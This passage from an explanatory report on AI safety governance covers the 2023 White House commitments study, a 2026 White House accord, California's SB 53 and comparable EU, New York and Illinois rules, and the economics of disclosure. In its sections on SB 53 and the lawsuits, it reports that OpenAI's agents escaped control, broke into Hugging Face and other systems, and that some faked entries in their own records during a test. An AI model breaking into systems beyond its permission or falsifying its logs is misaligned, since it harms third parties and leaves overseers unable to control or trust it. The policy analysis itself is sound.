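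The 64% average for public reporting covers both easy and difficult disclosures, and companies did much better on the easy ones. All sixteen described what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to sell them. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations. Five companies published the results of adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but only Anthropic and OpenAI published both.

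Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model report less than three months after the study's cut-off, which made the company's point for safety evaluations out of date.

Every company earned a point for information sharing by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The point for sharing with the government itself had a stricter standard, which required a company to provide information that was not public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it, because they had signed testing agreements with the institute.

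The high average for watermarking is misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks, many of them only because they did not make models that produce audio or images. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

Wang and colleagues give two averages for the security of model weights because they scored Palantir in two ways. In their tables they gave it full marks by default, because as far as they knew it did not develop frontier models, and the average is 22.9%. Elsewhere they counted it among eleven companies with a score of zero, and the average is 17%. Leaving Palantir out would be most sensible, since a company without frontier models has no such weights to protect, and would give an average of 18%. Security of model weights has the lowest average under all three methods, and the overall average rounds to 53% with either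 of the researchers' figures.

### What a score of zero means

One indicator for weight security is whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model. Anthropic earned the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had one. The researchers found no evidence of a program at OpenAI, so they gave it zero. OpenAI would have received the same score whether it had no program or had a good one that it did not describe in public.

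Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers, but it also got zero for this indicator because nothing it had published clearly showed that it used the service to protect its own AI systems.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments, and that describing a security program in detail could help a thief get around it. They still considered public evidence a fair test because the companies had made their promises in public and had said they supported transparency. This is reasonable if the score measures how much a company has shown, but less reasonable if a low score is taken as proof that the company broke its word.

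A score of zero is more informative for bug bounties, because a company that rewards people for finding faults wants them to know about the program. Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on that commitment, and most of the eight probably had no bounty that covered their AI models.

Some scores depend on the words a company uses. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. OpenAI had a board-level Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. The difference between Inflection and OpenAI could come from how each company named and described its teams rather than from what it did.

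The scores can be too high as well as too low. To treat all companies alike, the researchers gave points for positive steps regardless of contradictory conduct. For example, they credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with two child protection organizations, even though they noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

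The study also can't show that the pledge changed what companies did, because it has no measurement from before the pledge and no comparison with companies that did not sign. The researchers' automated search went back to the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed, and some of the evidence is even older. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through its role in a task force, for which the researchers cite a document from 2019, four years before the company signed.

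The better performance of the early signatories doesn't settle the question either. Companies that already did much of what the White House wanted had less to lose by signing early, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices were closer to the commitments.

The White House could have avoided some of this uncertainty by asking the companies for a report. It did not set up a system to monitor the promises, and there is no sign that Apple or any other low scorer faced a penalty. Eight companies did publish accounts of what they had done, but they judged for themselves whether it was enough. Meta, for example, said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

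Anthropic did better by publishing a page that listed each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it had taken. Readers could see which actions Anthropic meant, even if they disagreed about whether those actions were sufficient. The researchers recommended that other companies do the same, which would take them very little effort.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signers included Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledge.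 Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not sign the new accord.

The commitments fit on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative news site, quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

1. use "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
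2. give an internal team the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work
4. choose an independent committee of its board to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find

The companies do not promise to make any of this public or to report it to a government agency. The auditor reports to the board committee. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal analysis, warns that the public may have to rely on the companies' own statements about whether their systems passed.

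In this respect the accord is weaker than the 2023 pledge, which included public reporting and information sharing with governments. The five companies that signed both have not withdrawn their earlier promise to publish, though they could argue that state disclosure laws have since replaced it. xAI never made that promise.

The accord also has no official means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee the effort. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October under Jay Clayton and told AI companies to report incidents. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work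 with a 120-day clock*), which sounds stricter than anything in the accord.

### Dates for the first steps

The accord set no deadlines. According to CNA (2026), task force members met representatives of the six companies on 3 December, with SpaceX attending as xAI's parent company, and agreed on some dates.

- *By 31 December 2026*, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
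- *By 31 January 2027*, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review whether the company is complying with the accord.

The companies agreed to announce only one item, their process for internal controls. The White House did not specify how much detail they should give, so they could satisfy this with a short statement that a process exists.

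Reports differ on whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but says the consequences of missing one are unknown. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as describing official deadlines under a "nonbinding accord". With no known penalty, the deadlines are best understood as targets.

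The Seoul deadline seems to have helped even though it carried no penalty, but outsiders could check whether a company had met it by looking for a published document. If a company has not hired an auditor by December 31, outsiders will not know unless the company or the White House tells them.

The order of the dates is also slightly odd, because companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. An auditor could use that month to prepare or to advise on the standards, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging whether the company meets it. A company that writes its own standard can also make it easy to pass.

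### The accord and the lessons of 2023

Wang and colleagues recommended that governments word future commitments precisely, fit them to the companies that make them, and let the public verify them. The White House had already followed some of this advice in 2024, in a separate set of commitments to combat sexual images made or shared without consent. Meta and Microsoft, for instance, accepted different duties because they run different kinds of platforms.

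The 2026 accord is more precise than the 2023 pledge about who should check a company's work. An outsider with access could easily find out whether a company has an auditor or whether its board committee has met, but few people would agree on whether it had done enough to "protect children". The promise that models will not break into other systems is also fairly concrete, although the word "unintended" is open to dispute. For example, it is unclear whether the word covers an agent that attacks another company's server because a tester gave it careless instructions.

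The accord is much less precise about how well the controls must work. It doesn't define "robust" controls or an "independent" auditor. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing. Two companies could both say they had passed an audit, even if one auditor had spent months with the training data and the other had spent a week reading some documents. The companies have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, so this could improve.

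The accord also fits its signatories better than the earlier pledge did. The 2023 pledge asked companies that mostly did not develop models to protect their model weights. The accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which most of its signatories do as a main part of their business. Nvidia is the least obvious fit, because it is better known for the chips others use to train their models. All six companies still make the same promises, whether they keep their models on their own servers or let people download them. Monitoring a downloadable model during deployment is much harder, because the developer may not know who is running it.

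The accord does badly on public verification. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they had done for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Reports on the accord would then come out at the end of March 2027, two months after the last of the current deadlines. A company could name its auditor, give the date of the committee's first meeting, and state how many problems the auditor found and how many the company had fixed, all without revealing how to attack a model.

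Such a report would also help separate the accord's effects from what companies would have done anyway, a difficulty that limited the 2023 study. More than two weeks before the accord, Amodei and Sam Altman had both promised to host outside evaluators, so an audit at Anthropic or OpenAI would be weak evidence that the accord had worked. An audit at xAI would be better evidence, because xAI had made no firm promise of this kind in its safety framework.

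### Arguments for and against the accord

Supporters can argue that the accord relies on methods that have worked elsewhere. Banks and manufacturers already combine internal controls with independent audits and board oversight. According to Mondaq, a requirement to have effective controls and get them tested may outlast a detailed technical rule. This is probably the best argument for the accord, since AI is changing quickly and the companies know their systems better than any regulator.

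In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation. He added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

The board committee could be useful because companies are under pressure to release models quickly, even when tests have found a problem. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack, while its executives pressed for faster testing. Directors who received reports directly from the security team might have acted on those concerns. But OpenAI's safety framework already provided for a board committee to review decisions, so the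 new committees will need to hear about problems early and be willing to delay a release.

The signatories defended the accord. Zuckerberg wrote that the audits "should give people more confidence" in each company's technology, and told reporters that the accord was only a start. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said innovation and safety did not conflict. Amodei was more cautious and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

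Zuckerberg's argument would be more convincing if the companies had promised to publish something from the audits. Under the accord, customers may learn only that an audit took place.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected this approach. He told NPR, in comments that Duball quotes, that the only way to reduce the risks was through legal liability, regulation and changing the developers' race, whose harms fall on the public. A class action in California already seeks to hold OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face breach.

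The accord also leaves each company free to choose and pay its own auditor, as Anthropic did with Accenture, and to replace one it finds too critical.

Trump defended self-policing by telling reporters it was "very hard" for someone to come in and examine such complex models, but the companies have just promised to let outside auditors do this. The audits will be of little value if the work is too difficult for outsiders. METR's work suggests that skilled outsiders can do it, in which case the government could also require the audits.

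The accord leaves that possibility open, since its signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That may be its most useful sentence, because companies that have called these controls and audits "critical" will find it harder to argue later that a law requiring them is unreasonable. For now, the accord could improve how the six companies supervise themselves, but it gives the public almost no new information about whether they do.

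### The Dumfries House Principles

In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies signed an even more general pledge in the United Kingdom, called the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organizes conferences on British-American relations, drafted the principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III hosted at a country house in Scotland. According to LaCasse, the ten principles include fairness, human dignity, protection of the environment and human control over AI, and it is unclear whether they bind anyone. Developers also promise to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design", which could cover almost any kind of openness, from explaining a model's answers to publishing its test results. This may be fine as an ethical statement, and it could influence how companies talk about their aims, but to show that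 a company had broken the promise, an outsider would first have to decide what it had promised to disclose.

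## Laws that require publication, and what they add

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has allowed fines of up to $1 million for large AI developers that depart from their own safety frameworks. The Seoul commitments and the White House accord carry no such penalty. SB 53 made California the first state with a law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The EU's AI Act imposes comparable duties, as will New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) from 1 January 2027.

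These laws rely heavily on documents that developers were already publishing. California's legislature wrote in the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice. But it found that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient, and concluded that the state had to make reporting mandatory.

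### The company still writes the plan

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework has to cover, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, outside testers, security for unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, but it has to publish the framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year.

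California's SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul signatories had promised something similar, yet xAI dropped its capability thresholds in 2025 without a clear explanation. A large developer that did this in California today would probably break the law. But SB 53 sets no standard for a good justification, so a company can still weaken its framework as long as it gives a reason.

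The law also requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough, so companies that already published long system cards had little to add. A company that prefers to disclose less can comply with fairly short summaries.

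SB 53's basic duties apply to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations carried out in training. Only companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year need a framework, and only they can be fined under the law. A start-up with a very capable model and few sales would have to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but would not be fined if it failed to.

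### The four regimes compared

| | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue threshold | Much as in California | Much as in California |
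| What the public gets | Framework and transparency report | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model report where "necessary" | Framework and transparency report | Framework, transparency report and redacted audit report |
| What only a regulator gets | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Full framework, full model report and incident reports | Much as in California | Much as in California |
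| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What a company may redact | Trade secrets and material that affects security or public safety | Similar material, but only from the public summaries | Much as in California | Sensitive parts of the audit report |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

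The three state laws look alike because legislators copied from each other. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, in which Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and New York's amended law. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services receives the reports there, while California uses its Office of Emergency Services.

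Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. According to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), the developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys the model plus five years, publish a redacted version, and send copies to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The signatories of the White House accord did not promise to publish their auditors' findings, but those covered by the Illinois law will have to from 2028.

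*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a check on a developer's compliance. A company that followed a weak framework exactly could therefore pass.

The EU's AI Act contains the binding duties, and the code of practice describes one way to meet them. A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show another way that it complies with the Act. The Act's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, and it has no minimum revenue, so the Act can cover a developer such as Mistral even if SB 53 doesn't.

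### When the regulator sees more than the public

Signatories of the EU code give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a full report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report covers the tests, the safeguards and the company's reasons for going ahead with the model. The code's section on public transparency requires a company to publish only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company may also remove anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

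The company makes the first judgment about what is necessary, and the code sets no deadline for publishing the summary. A signatory could therefore give the AI Office hundreds of pages on time and publish a few paragraphs months later. The detailed system cards that people in Europe can read today are still published mostly voluntarily or because of California's law.

California's regulator also receives information that the public won't see. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries, like incident reports, are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report on incidents, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, so a reader may learn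 how many incidents developers reported but not which companies had them.

The legislature exempted such reports on the grounds that they could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason for secrecy while a security hole is open, but a weaker reason to withhold a company's name a year after it has fixed the problem.

SB 53 requires developers who redact the documents they publish to describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and to keep the unredacted original for five years. METR's pilot assessment of four companies had no such rule.

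The law also protects staff who work on serious risks if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This could reveal hidden problems, though mainly to officials, since the new protection doesn't cover telling a journalist.

### A report that comes three weeks late

Suppose a large developer opens an "Experimental" version of a new model to the public on 1 March 2027 and publishes its report three weeks later, on 22 March. The gap was almost the same for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, when no law set a deadline.

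Under California's SB 53, the report is due before or when the developer "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Calling the model "Experimental" makes no difference by itself. Anyone can use the model on 1 March, so the report is three weeks late and the company risks a fine of up to $1 million. The law doesn't specify whether a three-week delay counts as one violation or several.

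The developer's one plausible defense is that giving outsiders a model primarily so that they can develop or evaluate it is not deployment. This exemption clearly protects a trial with twenty hired testers. A company might argue that it also covers a public experiment, because user feedback helps improve the model, but people who use a free chatbot to write their emails are not primarily evaluating it. A court would probably reject the argument, though none seems to have ruled on it.

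Whether the developer has complied with SB 53 also depends on which document is late. If it publishes short summaries of its risk assessments on 1 March and a 200-page system card on 22 March, it has probably complied, because the law requires only the summaries.

New York and Illinois closely follow California's definitions, so the answer should be the same as for California. Illinois may be slightly stricter about timing. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* refers to reports "before deploying" a model, whereas California also accepts a report published at release. Either state could fine a repeat offender up to $3 million.

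*European Union.* The deadline depends on when the developer first places the model on the EU market. A free version counts if the company supplies it as part of its business, so the Experimental label is again irrelevant. A company that launches only in the United States on 1 March therefore has no EU deadline yet. For a launch in Europe, the code requires the company to get the full model report to the AI Office by the day of release. It allows a delay of up to 15 business days, exactly the time from 1 March to 22 March, if the office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report.

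The same delay could therefore break the law in three American states but be acceptable in the EU. A company that had shown the model only to testers would not break the American laws, because their definitions of deployment exclude this. None of the four regimes would require a public report on a model that the developer used only internally during those three weeks, however capable it was.

### The first complaint under SB 53

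OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The dispute was about the framework's wording. The Midas Project said the framework required special safeguards at the High level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

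OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the new model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's top benchmark results for completing tasks autonomously.

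The Midas Project's complaint is reasonable on timing, because OpenAI could have clarified its framework before it released the model. Whether OpenAI broke the law is less clear, because a court would first have to decide what the framework meant and then whether OpenAI had followed it. SB 53 excuses a false statement made in good faith if it was reasonable under the circumstances, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework.

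The attorney general's office told *Fortune* that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine under SB 53 has become public. Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and requires little more than following it and describing it honestly. But this also gives companies a reason to write vague plans, using language such as "we may consider", which is almost impossible to violate, instead of firm thresholds that a prosecutor can now quote.

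### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face may not have been a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, even though hundreds of agents escaped OpenAI's control and broke into the company. Three of the law's four definitions require death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), and the attack did no harm on that scale.

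The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A prosecutor could argue that this definition applies to OpenAI's agents, because some faked entries in their own records during a test of hacking rather than of deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to pass a test and that nothing they did showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal looks even less likely to qualify.

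The EU code would probably have been clearer, because it lists cyberattacks as serious incidents and sets a five-day deadline for the first report. But it is uncertain how that rule applies to the unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack.

State officials turned to older laws. On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts told Sam Altman in a letter that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of any earlier break-in by its models and any concerns staff had raised about testing. None of these states has a law like SB 53, but a court can punish a company for destroying evidence it should have kept.

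The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' most advanced hacking abilities until it showed that it could do so safely. Their concern was understandable, since such a test had led to the attack. But these tests are how a developer learns whether a model has dangerous cyber abilities, so a long halt would leave it with less to put in a model report.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. He sued on 16 November, alleging in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The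 complaint's cover page does not list SB 53 among the statutes.

The difference in remedies may explain that choice. SB 53 provides for fines, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The complaint states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese summary of an NBC report. Without the investigation, outsiders would probably not know how many cases OpenAI had left unpublished.

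The subpoenas otherwise seem to have produced little. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office, had published detailed technical reports, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The court has not yet ruled on these claims, but the dispute shows that even a state with a frontier AI law and subpoena power can struggle to get a full list of incidents from a developer.

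A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had sued earlier, on 29 September, asking a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). The group was not a victim of the attack, but says it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating the public. It relies on California's laws against unfair competition and unauthorized computer access (Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*). It could not have sued for a fine under SB 53, because only the attorney general can.

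Florida went further and sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, and it issued requests for information the same month. A request does not mean the Commission has found a violation, but under the AI Act it can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Neither the UK nor the OECD could impose such fines for answers to its questionnaire.

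### Arguments for keeping disclosure voluntary

Speed is an advantage of voluntary disclosure. In 2023 the UK government obtained safety policies from seven companies within weeks. Illinois's bill dates from January 2025, according to BillTrack50, and the first audits under it can't begin until three years later. By then, developers may be using very different models and tests.

A law can avoid much of this problem by requiring publication and leaving the content to the company. Anthropic published five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026, while SB 53 was in force. California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year. But legislators wrote the narrow definition of an incident in 2025 with mass casualties in mind, and most of the attacks of 2026 fell outside it.

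A related argument is that nobody can yet measure the dangers well enough to write rules about them. If a law required every developer to run a particular biology benchmark, companies might train their models to do well on it, and legislators might treat a good score as proof of safety. This is a strong argument against a statute that sets pass marks, but none of the four regimes sets them. Poor measurement is also a reason to let more researchers see the evidence, as Ajeya Cotra argued.

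This criticism applies more strongly to Illinois's audit requirement, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised but can't yet certify that its model is safe. A published audit should therefore list what the auditor checked, or readers may mistake it for a certification of safety.

The laws allow redactions and confidential reporting, which deal reasonably well with the risk that detailed reports could help attackers. But the public then has to trust an agency to read the restricted material and act on it. A small state office that receives a technical summary every three months may not have the staff to notice what is missing.

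A more practical objection is that conflicting rules are costly. Levi and colleagues warn of a growing patchwork of state laws. OpenAI (2025) raised the problem before SB 53 passed, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

The three states use nearly the same template for frameworks and model reports, so one good system card could probably satisfy all of them. Incident reporting is more difficult because a company may have 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California and five days in Europe, and each law defines an incident differently. The company can report everything by the earliest deadline, but its staff would be writing these reports in the first days of an emergency. A shared form and definition would remove most of the extra work without weakening any of the laws.

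### Arguments for making it mandatory

The best argument for a mandate is that it covers companies that would not disclose voluntarily. Six of the twenty Seoul signatories never published a framework, and Meta and xAI faced no consequences for staying out of the OECD's scheme. Under a voluntary system, the public learns most about the companies most willing to disclose, and those may not be the most dangerous.

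The thresholds weaken this argument somewhat. SB 53 probably doesn't require a framework from several of the companies that missed the Seoul deadline, because they are too small or train with too little computing power. The EU's lower threshold covers more developers, but the public learns less about each one. A state can also find it very hard to enforce a fine against a company with no office or assets in the country. The American laws are therefore most effective against large American developers, nearly all of which already published something.

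Supporters also expect mandates to make disclosures easier to verify, but this has largely yet to happen. SB 53 created no inspectors and gives outsiders no right to see test records. It gives staff a protected way to report false statements, which may be more useful than an inspection because employees know where to look. Illinois adds auditors, but the developer hires them, so they have the same conflict of interest as evaluators that developers invite voluntarily. New York and California could compare audit reports from Illinois with what a company has told their own agencies.

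California's maximum fine of $1 million is small. It equals about 18 hours of sales for a company that only just reaches the state's revenue threshold, and much less for the leading developers. The EU's maximum is more serious because it rises with a company's revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, compared with at most $1 million in California for the same violation.

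SB 53 can probably do more than the size of its fine suggests. The law makes it illegal for a large developer to make a false statement about following its framework. Bonta's complaint shows how useful a company's statements can be to a prosecutor, since it repeatedly contrasts OpenAI's assurances about safe testing with what its agents did. Customers, investors and other states can make the same comparison.

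A company could respond to this risk by promising less, although a law can at least require it to publish something. To stop developers from publishing only vague statements, a legislature would have to set a minimum standard for content. SaferAI's governance criteria, such as having an executive risk officer, would be a sensible place to start.

### A federal standard

In the United States, disclosure requirements came mainly from state law because Congress had not passed a law of its own. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he cited "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". In September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI called for mandatory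 national safety rules the same month, Reuters reported.

The states and companies calling for a federal law don't necessarily want the same one. The attorneys general want a federal law but also defend their right to act without one, and Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to block state regulation. A developer gains most from a federal law if it replaces the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, and in 2026 he chose a voluntary accord over a statute, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

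As a compromise, SB 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's, if those rules are in a federal law, regulation or guidance document and are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses the federal rules and then breaks them also violates SB 53. This option is much narrower than what OpenAI asked for in 2025, since it covers only incident reporting and does not accept the EU code. The White House accord could not serve as the substitute because it has no incident-reporting rules.

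Congress could extend this approach to the rest of the law, with a single deadline and form for all states. This would benefit the public if Congress also required developers to publish their frameworks and model reports. If Congress overrode the state laws and required only confidential reports to a federal agency, developers would have clearer duties, but the public would lose its legal right to read those documents.

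## Why developers and governments publish, and why they hold back

Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, when no law required them. Mistral promised one at the Seoul summit and apparently never published it. Since about 1980, economists have studied why some companies volunteer information and others don't, mostly with sellers of goods and shares in mind. In the simplest version of their theory, almost every company discloses even when no law requires it. The ways this version fails help explain what AI developers do.

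### Why silence should look bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie, but may be vague or say nothing. A buyer who hears "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

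The argument also works for safety if people can rank developers on one scale. Suppose the quality of developers' safety work is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each developer knows its own score, and the audience assumes that a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones. If nobody publishes, that average is 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing its score and does so. The average for those still silent is then 25, which gives developers above 25 a reason to publish. The average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25. After seven rounds of this process, which economists call unraveling, only developers with a score below 1 are still silent.

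Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying. Under his assumptions, it adds nothing, because sellers who cannot lie already tell buyers everything. California's SB 53 prohibits false statements and also requires publication, so its publication requirement would be unnecessary under those assumptions.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer has to respond with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavorable. Some groups that score AI companies do roughly this. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave a company zero for any practice it had not described publicly, which creates the pressure to disclose that unraveling depends on. There is much less evidence that ordinary customers treat silence this way.

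### When publishing has a cost

Publishing a safety result can reveal a commercial secret, help an attacker or take staff time. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* credits Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) with showing that a fixed cost of disclosure is enough to stop the unraveling.

Suppose publishing costs a developer 10 points, and let T be the score at which it doesn't matter to the developer whether it publishes. If it publishes, the audience values it at T, and it keeps T − 10 after the cost. If it stays silent, it gets the average of the silent developers, who lie evenly between 0 and T, so it gets T/2. The two are equal when:

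T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20

A developer with a score of 30 keeps 20 points if it publishes and would get only 10 if it stayed silent, so it publishes. A developer with a score of 15 would keep only 5 points by publishing, so it stays silent. The worst fifth of developers therefore stay silent. The audience judges these developers correctly on average, but it can't distinguish a 2 from an 18. An investor who owns shares in many companies may find this acceptable, but it is worse for safety, because one very careless developer could do most of the harm.

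In this example, the threshold is always twice the cost. At a cost of 50, even a perfect developer gains nothing by publishing, so no one publishes.

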